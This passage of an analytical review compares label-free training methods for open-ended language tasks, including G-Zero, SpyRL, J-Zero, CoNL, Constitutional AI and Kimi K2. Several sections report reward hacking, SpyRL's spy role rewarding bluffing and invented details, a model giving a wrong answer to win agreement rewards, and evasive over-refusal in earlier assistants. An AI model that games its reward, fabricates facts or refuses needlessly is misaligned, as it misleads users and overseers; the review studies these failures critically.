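The average rose by 1.48 points for Qwen and 1.13 for Llama. Four of the seven scores in the average are different ways of marking the same IFEval answers, so it mostly reflects how well a model follows checkable instructions. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended answers, Llama gained 3.74 points and Qwen lost 0.47.

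That is weak evidence for a method designed for open-ended tasks. Llama's whole gain on AlpacaEval came in the second round, after a slight fall in the first, and each result comes from a single run. The comparisons also relied on a judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B. In the *J-Zero* experiments, rerunning G-Zero on two Qwen base models raised their scores on open-ended benchmarks by 1.31 and 2.08 points, but the scores declined after the second round.

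Qwen's gain in mathematics is larger and doesn't depend on a judge. It is also surprising, because less than 10% of the training pairs involved mathematics, while almost half involved advice and writing. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a "logical depth" from open-ended tasks that carried over to mathematics. A simpler explanation is that a model without post-training can improve a lot by learning to lay out its work in an orderly way. The first 100 pairs produced 1.24 of the 2.97 points gained in the first round, which suggests that the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had. Llama, which had already been through post-training, gained only half a point.

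### A large shift can make an answer worse

Huang and colleagues are right that no model grades the answers in G-Zero, but the hint score doesn't measure quality. If the formula summed the differences in logs instead of averaging them, its expected value would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Solver's answers without the hint and its answers with it. That divergence measures how different the two sets of answers are and doesn't depend on which set is better.

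For example, a hint to write the condolence letter as a limerick would receive a higher reward than a hint to mention a fond memory, because the ordinary letter would be far less likely under the limerick hint. The Proposer's instructions ask for hints that lead to a better response, and an untrained Proposer will usually comply. But training rewards only the shift in likelihood, so it can gradually weaken that tendency. In Language Self-Play, the main defense against nonsense was a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but Huang and colleagues leave this penalty out of the Proposer's training.

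The filter for the Solver's pairs would remove some strange hints, since it discards the half with the highest scores. But it ranks the hints only against one another, so if all of them become stranger, the half it keeps will too.

Even when a hint is sensible, it can be hard to tell whether the hinted answer is better. One of the published requests is for a short pitch asking a non-profit organization to support school art programs. The hint recommends opening with a "compelling anecdote or statistic" but doesn't supply one. The hinted email states that students who take part in the arts are four times more likely to be recognized for academic achievement. G-Zero doesn't check that figure, and the training would favor the email just as much if the model had made it up. Another request is for a diaper slogan. Without the hint, the Solver offered ten, including "Eco-Friendly, Eco-Friendly,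 and Still Gentle". With the hint, it offered one slogan and a paragraph explaining why it works, but a client might well prefer the list.

In a third round on Llama, the Solver's answers had become so short that the filters rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs, and training could not continue. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking. They think the Proposer kept raising its score with increasingly odd hints that changed the Solver's probabilities a lot but no longer contained useful advice. They also blame their version of DPO, which averages over tokens and so can reward shorter answers.

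This account casts doubt on how Huang and colleagues interpret an earlier result. Hint scores rose between the first and second rounds, which they attribute to an arms race in which a stronger Solver forces the Proposer to find more substantial hints. But the scores would also have risen if the hints were merely getting odder. Llama's AlpacaEval score peaked just before the collapse, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem in advance.

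Huang and colleagues warn that the method risks value drift because no human feedback guides it. For instance, a model might come to favor elaborate structure over helpfulness or safety. They recommend a final safety check or occasional human review.

### SpyRL: hiding part of the task from one player

SpyRL borrows from self-supervised learning, in which a program hides part of the data and a model learns to recover it. Because the program keeps a record of what it hid, it can check the result without a human label. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to open-ended tasks by hiding part of the input from one player and asking all the players to identify that player. The game is based on the party game Who Is the Spy?, which *Vision-Zero* had already adapted to train models that work with images.

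A round has four steps:

1. A program picks a text and secretly makes one of five players the spy.
2. The other four players, called civilians, get the whole text. The spy gets a copy with one continuous stretch removed, which is 20% of the text for summaries and stories and 40% for mathematics.
3. All five players do the same task, such as summarizing the text.
4. Each player reads all five results and votes for the likely spy, or abstains.

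In the summary and story versions, the tasks come from existing datasets, which provide long government reports to summarize and prompts for stories. The players write their own problems only in the mathematics version, where they base them on web pages and then solve them. SpyRL therefore replaces the verifier but still relies mostly on human-derived tasks.

The voting reward is simple. A player earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The performing reward, for the summary or story itself, depends on the votes that each player receives. Let *m*<sub>s</sub> be the number of votes for the spy, *m*<sub>j</sub> the number for civilian *j*, and *m̄* the average number per civilian. With four civilians, the rewards are

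$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_s - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}\,(m_s - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m),$$

where β sets the stakes between the spy and the civilians and λ sets the penalty for a civilian who attracts more suspicion than the others. Suppose the players write condolence letters from a page of notes about the father, and the spy's copy lacks the paragraph about his years as a ferry pilot. Three players vote for the spy, and two vote for Civilian A, whose letter is vague. The civilians average half a vote each. If β and λ are both 1, the rewards are:

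| Player | Votes received | Performing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Civilian A | 2 | 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875 |
| Civilians B, C and D | 0 each | 0.625 + 0.5 = +1.125 each |

The rewards add up to zero. The three players who found the spy also earn a voting reward of 1 each, and the two who voted for Civilian A earn none.

The spy is at a disadvantage and will usually lose. To allow for this, the method keeps a running average of the rewards for each role and subtracts it from each reward in that role. If spies have lately averaged −3, a reward of −2.5 counts as a good result for a spy. Without this correction, the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

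Training also alternates between voting and writing, improving one skill at a time. It switches to writing once the voters identify the spy about 90% of the time, and back to voting when their error rate reaches 40%. When Wang and colleagues trained both skills together in the mathematics version, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five benchmarks fell from 42.4 to 35.3. Alternating training raised it from 42.4 to 50.8. They attribute the drop with joint training to a vicious circle in which weak voters give misleading rewards, the writing gets worse, and the voters have less to learn from. Freezing the voters avoided the collapse, but the gains soon leveled off.

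### What the game improved

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers from before and after training. They showed GPT-4o every pair in both orders to limit position bias, and repeated the comparisons with another judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash.

| Model and task | Win rate according to GPT-4o | Win rate according to Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, summaries (mean of five test sets) | 75.4% | 76.1% |
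| Qwen3-8B, creative writing (mean of two test sets) | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, summaries | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, creative writing | 78.2% | 81.6% |

The untrained models scored about 52% against themselves, so these are large gains. They are also supported by the 8-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L score on summaries of government reports, which rose from 29.0 to 34.1. ROUGE-L measures overlap with reference summaries and doesn't use a judge. In addition, ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They placed the trained 4-billion-parameter model above its untrained version for 80% of the prompts in one test set and 85% in the other.

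The student rankings are the best evidence that the stories improved, although only one student rated each prompt. Wang and colleagues also use the rankings to check GPT-4o's judgments. When GPT-4o preferred the SpyRL story, the students agreed 91% of the time. But the students preferred SpyRL's stories in roughly 80% of all comparisons, so a judge that always chose SpyRL would have agreed with them almost as often.

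R-Zero and Absolute Zero did much worse on these tasks, but they were designed for problems with checkable answers. A more useful comparison is with a model trained on rubric grades from GPT-4o, which cost about $900. SpyRL won 48.9% of comparisons with that model on one set of stories and 48.2% on the other. It did slightly better on novelty and emotion and slightly worse on coherence and consistency. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons and might favor the model trained on its own grades, so the near tie is a good result for SpyRL.

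The gains did not carry over well to other tasks. A model trained on summaries won 59.1% of creative writing comparisons with its untrained version, but one trained on mathematics won only 40.9%. The mathematics game evidently made creative writing worse, even though it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven reasoning benchmarks.

### The judge inside the game

The model card for a version of SpyRL trained on mathematics makes two claims that are too strong: that training used no reward model and no LLM judge, and that "avoiding suspicion requires producing genuinely better output".

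The voting reward does rest on a fact, because the program knows who the spy was and no one has to judge whether a vote was correct. This protects the voters from the failure that Pu and colleagues saw when they rewarded agreement and the model learned to repeat one answer. A model rewarded for agreement can even abandon correct reasoning. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model worked out the right answer to a science question, 68.4 grams, but gave 0, which earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. If SpyRL's voters all chose the first player every time, they would agree but be right in only one round out of five.

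The performing reward has no such protection. It depends on how many players suspect the writer, and each suspicion is a language model's opinion, formed by reading the answers. In their pseudocode, Wang and colleagues label these rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". The voting instructions for stories also look a lot like a rubric, since they list faults to watch for, such as being off-theme, shallow, poorly constructed, unoriginal or unlike the other stories. People wrote those criteria, and the instructions for writing the stories contain similar ones, such as a turning point and fresh imagery. So SpyRL does have a judge, though an unusual one, because training makes it better at a task with a known answer.

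But the voter's task is to find the player with missing information, who may not have written the worst story. A good voter should still name a spy who writes a moving story on the wrong theme, and shouldn't name a civilian whose story is dull but mentions every detail of the prompt. The voting reward encourages the model to use the criteria about craft and creativity only when they help to identify the spy, so a model could get better at voting while getting worse at judging the quality of stories.

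Accurate votes also provide little information about the quality of the civilians' work. If all five votes go to the spy, every civilian earns the same reward, regardless of how good their story was. Civilians' rewards differ only when some voters fail to pick the spy.

Wang and colleagues tested how well suspicion tracks quality. They ran 100 games each for summaries and stories, and had GPT-4o rank the five results in every game. On average, players with more votes ranked worse. But these averages include the spies, who worked from incomplete texts and so would tend to attract votes and write worse answers even if votes were unrelated to quality among the other four players. Leaving out the spies would give a better test.

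How much this matters depends on the task. A good summary has to cover the whole report, so a player who missed a fifth of it will probably write a worse one, and finding that player comes close to finding the worst summary. A player who misses part of a story prompt is less likely to write a worse story. Wang and colleagues describe removing only 20% of the prompt, but the published instructions tell the players that the spy gets none of it. If the spy gets no prompt, the theme alone would often reveal the spy, and finding the spy would be an even weaker test of quality.

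The strong results for stories are therefore puzzling. The game might teach more about writing than one would expect from its rules, or the stories might improve because the model learns to follow the criteria in the instructions more closely. Rerunning the story game without those criteria would help separate the two explanations.

### Looking well informed

The game is harder to apply to advice than to summaries or stories. If the players advise the nurse who is thinking of becoming a teacher, and the spy's copy leaves out the nurse's savings, the voters could probably spot the adviser who never mentions money. But if three civilians recommend staying in nursing and the fourth recommends leaving, voters may suspect the fourth just for disagreeing, especially if the voting instructions treat disagreement as a warning sign. Training would then push the model toward its own majority opinion,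 with no evidence that the majority is right.

The spy's role raises a different concern, because one player in five writes without all the information and earns more by hiding the gap. Wang and colleagues write that this stage encourages answers that are "both higher-quality and more deceptive". The spy might fill the gap in a summary with a plausible finding that the report doesn't contain, or invent a memory of the father in the condolence letter. A spy that admitted part of the notes was missing would be identified at once and receive the lowest reward in the game.

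Bluffing may not carry over to ordinary use, because four of the five roles are civilians, and playing them trains the same model to use the information it has. Win rates and overlap with a reference summary are poor measures of whether it carries over, because an invented detail can read well and reduce overlap only slightly. A more direct test would be to give the model an incomplete report before and after training and compare how often it points out the gap.

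## Training the judge inside the loop: J-Zero

SpyRL's training makes its voters better at finding a spy, which isn't quite the same as judging quality. *J-Zero* (August 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the South Korean university KAIST, takes a more direct approach by training a Judge in the same loop as the Proposer and the Solver. The labels in the Judge's training pairs depend only on how the system produced each answer, so no model decides which answer is better.

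### The ceiling set by a frozen judge

A frozen Judge can train the Solver only on distinctions that the Judge can make. Suppose a Judge gives condolence letters higher scores for mentioning the dead man's life but scores warm and stale memories the same. Training favors letters that mention his life until all of the Solver's letters do. The scores are then nearly equal, and they can't help the Solver write a warmer letter.

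*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the reward model gives all of a model's answers almost the same score. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so a Judge can become less useful just because the Solver has changed.

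GRPO may turn this plateau into a decline, since it magnifies any small score differences that remain, even those caused by noise or a slight bias toward longer letters. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from experiments on writing and role-play that even a comprehensive fixed reward system can't stay reliable, because models learn to exploit the reward and its scores stop distinguishing between their answers.

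### Labels from how answers are made

J-Zero starts with two copies of a Qwen3 base model, one as Proposer (the paper's "Challenger") and one as Solver. The Judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 family that Language Self-Play used. Each round has three stages:

1. The Proposer trains for 5 steps. Its reward is 1 minus the Judge's mean score for the Solver's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, less a penalty for repeating itself.
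2. The Solver trains for 15 steps to raise the Judge's score. It practises only on the tasks where the Judge's scores for its answers vary most.
3. The Judge trains for 8 steps on new preference pairs.

Choosing tasks by the spread of their scores avoids a weakness in SCOPE, which selected tasks by their mean score and could keep one on which every answer scored the same. It may also remove some of the impossible requests that a Proposer can learn to write when worse answers raise its reward, as in Language Self-Play. If all the answers to such a request are equally bad, their scores hardly vary, so the Solver is unlikely to train on it.

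If the Judge labelled its own training pairs, it could reinforce its own biases, as the meta-judge did in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. J-Zero instead uses two kinds of pair in equal numbers:

- In a role pair, the Solver and the Proposer answer the same task, and the label prefers the Solver's answer. The Solver has trained to answer well, while the Proposer has trained only to write difficult tasks.
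- In a subtask pair, the Solver answers a task in one go and also in parts. The Proposer splits the task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answers each one, and the Proposer combines the results. The label prefers the combined answer.

In role pairs, the Judge sees nothing better than the Solver's current work, so the researchers added subtask pairs to expose it to stronger answers. The idea comes from iterated amplification, an older proposal to improve a weak system's work by dividing hard tasks into easier ones. One published example divides a family's week in Paris into transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. Other tasks are harder to divide. For a character sketch of an eighteenth-century aristocrat, the last subtask is to "craft the tone and style", which ought to apply to the whole piece. A condolence letter assembled from an opening, a memory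 and an offer of help could easily have an inconsistent tone.

The Judge trains on both kinds of pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard choice for reward models:

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^{+}) - J(x, y^{-})\big)$$

Here *J* is the Judge's raw score, *y*<sup>+</sup> is the answer labeled as better, *y*<sup>−</sup> is the other answer, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If the Judge gives the Solver's letter 1.2 and the Proposer's letter 0.7, the gap is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. Training then pushes the two scores apart with strength 1 − σ(gap).

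| Gap between the two scores | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the Judge clearly agrees with the label) | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 (the Judge slightly agrees) | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −1 (the Judge disagrees) | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Training changes the Judge most where its verdict differs from the label. This corrects the Judge's mistakes quickly, but wrong labels introduce new ones just as quickly.

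### What improved over ten rounds

The researchers compared J-Zero with R-Zero, which rewards agreement among the Solver's answers, and G-Zero, which rewards hints that change those answers. The open-ended average covers AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a creative writing test, all graded by other language models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B-Base: open-ended average | Qwen3-8B-Base: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B-Base: open-ended average |
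|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.22 | 9.58 | 12.93 | 13.23 |
| R-Zero | 11.38 | 12.66 | 18.37 | 15.54 |
| G-Zero | 9.20 | 10.89 | 18.39 | 15.31 |
| J-Zero | 28.56 | 20.81 | 33.53 | 23.41 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero's averages kept rising through all ten rounds, while those of R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round. AlpacaEval accounts for about two thirds of J-Zero's gain in the open-ended average at both model sizes. The smaller model's creative writing score rose from 20.8 to 30.4, but its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative part of Arena-Hard rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%.

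On IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, the smaller model rose from 47.4 to 59.0 and the larger one from 54.7 to 61.8, so the improvement doesn't just reflect the graders' taste. J-Zero also beat R-Zero on mathematics, R-Zero's specialty, by 2.8 points with the smaller model and 4.1 with the larger.

The comparison with R-Zero and G-Zero is uneven, however, because neither uses a reward model. J-Zero's Judge had learned from millions of preference pairs, some with human labels, before the first round. Open-ended scores also depend heavily on the experimental setup. In the G-Zero experiments, Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's AlpacaEval score from 8.94 to 8.04. In the J-Zero experiments, which used a different grader, R-Zero raised the same model's score by more than five points.

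Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, gained much less. Its open-ended average rose only from 16.97 to 17.32. The Qwen models were base models that hadn't yet learned to act as assistants, so training with any good reward model might have produced much of their gain.

### What training the Judge added

A fairer baseline for J-Zero is the same system with a frozen Judge. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

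| Version | Open-ended average | Average on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.58 | 44.91 |
| Frozen Judge | 16.37 | 52.72 |
| Judge trained on role pairs only | 18.71 | 53.20 |
| Judge trained on subtask pairs only | 19.55 | 53.68 |
| Judge trained on both | 20.81 | 54.38 |

With a frozen Judge, the Solver gained 6.8 points on open-ended tasks. Training the Judge as well raised the gain to 11.2 points. The two versions performed similarly for three rounds, and then the one with the frozen Judge leveled off. The researchers conclude that the Solver had learned as much as it could from the frozen Judge.

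The results with a smaller Judge complicate this explanation. The open-ended average was 19.58 with a frozen 3-billion-parameter Judge, more than three points higher than with the frozen 8-billion-parameter one. If a Judge's ability sets the ceiling, we would expect the larger Judge from the same family to do better. Training the smaller Judge raised the average to 22.33, so training helped at both sizes, but choosing a different frozen Judge made almost as much difference as training one. J-Zero reports only one result for each setting, so some of these differences may be chance.

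A changing reward may also help by being harder to exploit, even when the Judge doesn't get more accurate. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, an ICML 2026 paper, changing the rubric criteria during training kept a model improving past 1,000 steps, while the baselines leveled off or collapsed within a few hundred. Running J-Zero with randomly labelled pairs would show how much of its gain comes from the changing reward alone.

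### How often the labels were right

The researchers checked the labels with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model not used in the training. It read each pair of answers in both orders and picked the better one.

| Pair | Labels upheld in round one | Labels upheld later |
|---|---|---|
| Role pairs | 87.9% | about 66% |
| Subtask pairs | 21.1% | over half from round four, eventually 70–80% |

These figures leave out ties. Claude had to pick a winner every time, so a tie presumably means that it changed its choice when the order of the pair changed. These pairs are the closest calls, and the labels are probably less reliable on them.

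The researchers attribute the decline for role pairs to harder tasks, which the Solver and the Proposer both answer badly. They think subtask labels were poor at first because the Solver couldn't yet handle the subtasks. The Proposer may also have contributed. Role pairs are labeled on the assumption that it writes worse answers than the Solver, but in subtask pairs it writes the final text of the preferred answer. The instructions for Claude also describe leaked text such as "Subtask 1:" as a serious fault, which suggests that the Proposer wrote some of the combined answers badly.

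With equal numbers of each kind, only about 54.5% of the labels were right in round one, barely better than chance. Reward models can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped labels in a set of human preferences. One reward model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels swapped. It fell to chance only at 50%, where its scores increasingly followed length. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still scored 75.7% on RewardBench when half its labels were random, and 53.2% when all of them were.

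But the errors in J-Zero are systematic. Every subtask label prefers the combined answer, so the wrong labels all push the Judge toward whatever sets combined answers apart, which could be their format. When the Solver answers in one go, its instructions are to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, even if the task is to write a letter. The instructions for the combined answer ask for the final answer only. A Judge could match the labels by preferring answers that don't show their working, without learning anything about quality.

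The early errors seem to have done little lasting harm. The Judge trained only on subtask pairs still led to better results than the frozen Judge, although the label check didn't cover that run separately. One likely reason is that the Judge changed slowly. Each round trained it on 512 pairs (eight steps of 64), a tiny fraction of the number used to build the original reward model, so better labels in later rounds could outweigh the bad ones. But this depends on the labels improving. If dividing a task never leads to a better answer, as may be true of many poems, subtask pairs would teach the wrong preference in every round.

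### A standard that moves

The researchers required that the labels not depend on signals from the Judge. The labels don't depend on them directly, since the Judge doesn't score the pairs to label them. But the Solver has just trained to earn high scores from that Judge, so the Judge's preferences can still affect the labels through the Solver's answers. If the Judge slightly favors long letters, the Solver will learn to write longer letters than the Proposer, and the role pairs will then train the Judge to prefer longer letters.

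The same could happen with values. Suppose the Judge favors cautious advice, and the Solver learns to tell the nurse who wants to become a teacher to stay in nursing. When the Proposer recommends leaving, the role label marks the Solver's cautious answer as better, which strengthens the Judge's preference for caution. The label correctly records which model wrote the advice, but authorship isn't evidence that the advice is good.

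Training starts from human preferences that enter the system through Skywork-Reward-V2 before the first round. No one adds human judgments after that, so training can move away from those preferences.

A frozen Judge provides a fixed standard, so if its average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the answers have changed in a way that it scores more highly. When the Judge changes too, the rise could come from the answers, the Judge or both. The Bradley–Terry loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. From inside the loop, value drift could therefore look just like progress. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a paper on robots and self-driving vehicles, calls for self-improving systems to have judges outside the loop. For this purpose, J-Zero could have its original Judge score each round's answers to a fixed set of tasks. The original Judge has biases, but they would stay the same from round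 to round.

The researchers partly addressed this concern by testing the Judge after each round on RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark of answer pairs unrelated to the training pairs. Its average accuracy rose steadily from 92.6% to 94.0%, with a 3.7-point gain on chat. The improvement came from hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. On easy pairs, in which the better answer is more elaborate, accuracy slipped from 97.4% to 96.7%.

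So the Judge became less influenced by elaborate style, the opposite of what we would expect if role pairs had mainly reinforced a preference for polish. However, accuracy on RM-Bench's normal pairs, which fall between easy and hard, rose by only 0.01 points. The Judge may have learned to discount style without getting much better at recognizing substance. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, so its results also provide little evidence about whether training changed the Judge's preferences in stories or its reliance on the nurse's career.

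### CoNL: rewarding critiques that help

Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, use another signal to train a model's judgment: whether its criticism helps others improve their answers. In their method, CoNL, four copies of one model work on the same question, each with a persona such as a skeptic or a formalist. The conversation has four stages:

1. Each copy writes an answer.
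2. Each copy ranks the answers and criticizes them, without seeing the others' rankings.
3. Each copy revises its own answer.
4. Each copy ranks the revised answers.

A Bradley–Terry model converts each set of rankings into scores. If an answer's score rises from *V*<sub>init</sub> to *V*<sub>final</sub>, every copy that criticized it earns

$$\max(0,\; V_{\text{final}} - V_{\text{init}}).$$

In one published case, a critic found a counting error, the writer fixed it, and the score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic earned 0.28. In another, a critic attacked a correct proof with invalid reasoning, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.80, and the critic earned nothing. Copies also earn rewards for writing highly ranked answers and for agreeing with the majority in the final ranking. The first ranking earns no reward, which removes the incentive to rank an answer low at first and be rewarded when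 its score rises.

On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87.1% accuracy with CoNL. Rewarding the majority answer in the same kind of conversation gave 78.8%, and CoNL without the reward for critiques gave 83.5%. The conversations corrected 82.4% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.1% of the initially right ones wrong. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, these rates were 41.2% and 9.4%.

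All these January 2026 experiments used questions with checkable answers, where pointing out a real error can be decisive. The ICML 2026 version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* adds creative writing, health advice and research planning. Its summary reports that CoNL clearly beat other methods that train without labels.

CoNL is more circular than J-Zero, because the same model writes the critiques and judges whether they helped. The final ranking compares the revised answers with one another, not with the drafts. If all four answers improve equally, their scores stay the same and no critic receives a reward. If one answer is unchanged while the others get worse, its critics receive a reward.

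*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) warns of a related problem, where a generic critique can earn a high reward because the revision improved for unrelated reasons. Sui and Hooi reply that writers can defend their answers against bad critiques, and that the other copies see the defense before they rank. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang (2026) found that accurate criticism often failed to change the next answer in one arrangement for solving mathematics problems.

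A condolence letter may contain no error to find. Suppose one copy writes frankly about the father's quarrels with his son, and the other three judge this too raw. A critique that gets the passage removed will earn a reward, even if the colleague would have valued the honesty. Sui and Hooi acknowledge that agreement among the copies may not match quality on subjective tasks. They defend the method on the grounds that it starts from post-trained models whose rankings already reflect quality to some extent.

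## Judging by written principles: Constitutional AI and Kimi K2

When the copies in CoNL rank condolence letters, they rely mostly on preferences the model already has. Some developers of commercial models instead write down what makes an answer good and have a model judge by that text. Most of the text applies across many tasks, whereas in POP and SCOPE the model writes a new rubric for each task.

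### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Their earlier assistant had learned from crowdworkers' comparisons, and the workers had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new assistant, they wrote a list of short principles, called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

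The first stage starts from a model that has learned from human feedback to be helpful, even with harmful requests:

1. The model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, someone wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. An instruction asks the model what is harmful about its answer, and it writes a critique. Here it points out that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
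3. The model rewrites the answer, now advising against the idea.
4. It repeats the critique and the rewriting until it has four revisions, each guided by a principle picked at random from a set of 16.

A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate model compares them using one of 16 principles and gives the probability that each is better. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A reward model learns from these probabilities, which replace human judgments of harm, and from 135,296 comparisons in which people picked the more helpful answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

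A model also wrote most of the tasks, years before R-Zero or Language Self-Play:

| Requests | Written by people | Written by a model, used in both stages | Written by a model, used only in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 | 491,142 |
| Ordinary | 135,296 | 0 | 474,300 |

People wrote about 14% of the nearly 1.3 million requests in the reinforcement learning stage. The Proposer received no reward, and nothing measured how difficult its requests were. The researchers got the first 140,335 model-written requests by showing a pretrained model a few examples and having it write more, so its requests probably stayed close to what people had already thought to try.

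### What the principles achieved

Crowdworkers talked with the assistants and chose between two models' replies at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional assistants were less harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the first stage alone, however, the constitutional assistant was more harmful and less helpful than the one trained on human labels.

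The comparison is not quite even, as Bai and colleagues point out. For this comparison, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The human labels came from an earlier period, when workers had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. Part of the constitution's advantage therefore came from being up to date. This is a real benefit of written standards, since a developer can change a sentence much faster than it can collect another hundred thousand labels. But the result doesn't show that the model judged harm better than people with the same instructions would have.

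It is also unclear how much the wording of the principles mattered. Using more principles did not make the revised answers score as less harmful, but this is a weak test because many of the 16 were similar. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference. These results suggest to me that the model already had a usable idea of harm from its earlier training, and that the principles mainly prompted it to use that idea.

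With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. In one case, it rejected the idea that white people are superior to other races and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This looks like ordinary reward hacking, since such reassurance presumably scored well in almost any reply.

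Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They also made the labels less confident. If a label gives the better answer a probability of *p*, the reward model fits it best when the gap between its two scores is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 1. At *p* = 0.99, the ideal gap is about 4.6. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the gap to about 0.41. If two answers start out equally likely and the penalty for moving away from the reference model has β = 1, the larger gap would ideally make the preferred answer 99 times as likely as the other, and the smaller gap only 1.5 times. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. A drawback of the limit is that an obvious case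 and a fairly close one can get the same label.

### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Constitutional AI used a separate model to compare answers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave that job to the model in training. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that learned partly from tasks with verifiers, such as mathematics and coding, and partly from open-ended ones. On open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 writes several answers as the Solver (the "actor") and then, as the Judge (the "critic"), compares them in pairs. The critic uses three kinds of rubric:

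- Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- Two prescriptive rubrics forbid an answer to open by complimenting the user or the question, or to explain why it is a good answer.
- Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot introduced the prescriptive rubrics to prevent reward hacking. For example, the sentence "This letter is warm, personal and appropriately brief" may sway a judge without improving the letter. For instructions with explicit requirements, Moonshot also added a check for false claims that an answer meets them.

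The rubrics still leave much of the judgment to the critic. For a letter of condolence, one core rubric rewards leaving out unnecessary detail, another rewards a suitably empathetic tone, and the third rewards respectful neutrality. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, the critic may weigh it against its "internal priors", the preferences it has already learned.

The loss compares each answer's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the average reward *r̄* for the *K* answers to the same task:

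$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero when the log-probability of each answer has changed by (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*)/τ. With τ = 0.5, an answer that scores half a point above average should become about 2.7 times as likely. Like Language Self-Play, this method leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Because π<sub>old</sub> is the previous version of the model, the penalty limits how far the model moves in one update without tying it to where it started. Moonshot trains on hand-picked examples at the same time, which should somewhat limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. It also penalizes answers that exceed a length limit for their type of task.

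### Calibrating the critic with verifiers

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with Kimi K2's answers to tasks that have verifiers. For example, if the critic ranks a polished but wrong solution to a mathematics problem above a plain correct one, the verifier's result reveals the mistake, and training can correct it. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to tasks that no verifier can check.

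This gives the critic a signal from outside the model, which the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lacked. The signal could well weaken general biases, such as a preference for longer or tidier answers. It is much less likely to teach the critic which memory of a dead father would comfort his son, because no mathematics problem depends on that. SpyRL's voters, which are trained to find the spy, have a similar limitation.

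Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tests. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, it won 85.0% of comparisons, while the best of the six other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, won 72.8%. On the hard prompts it won 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%. In July 2025, it ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on blind user votes, and first among open models, with more than 3,000 votes. The votes matter most here because they come from people rather than a language model. But all these scores are for the finished model, so we can't tell from them how much of the performance came from the critic, let alone from calibrating it.

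### A taste for confident answers

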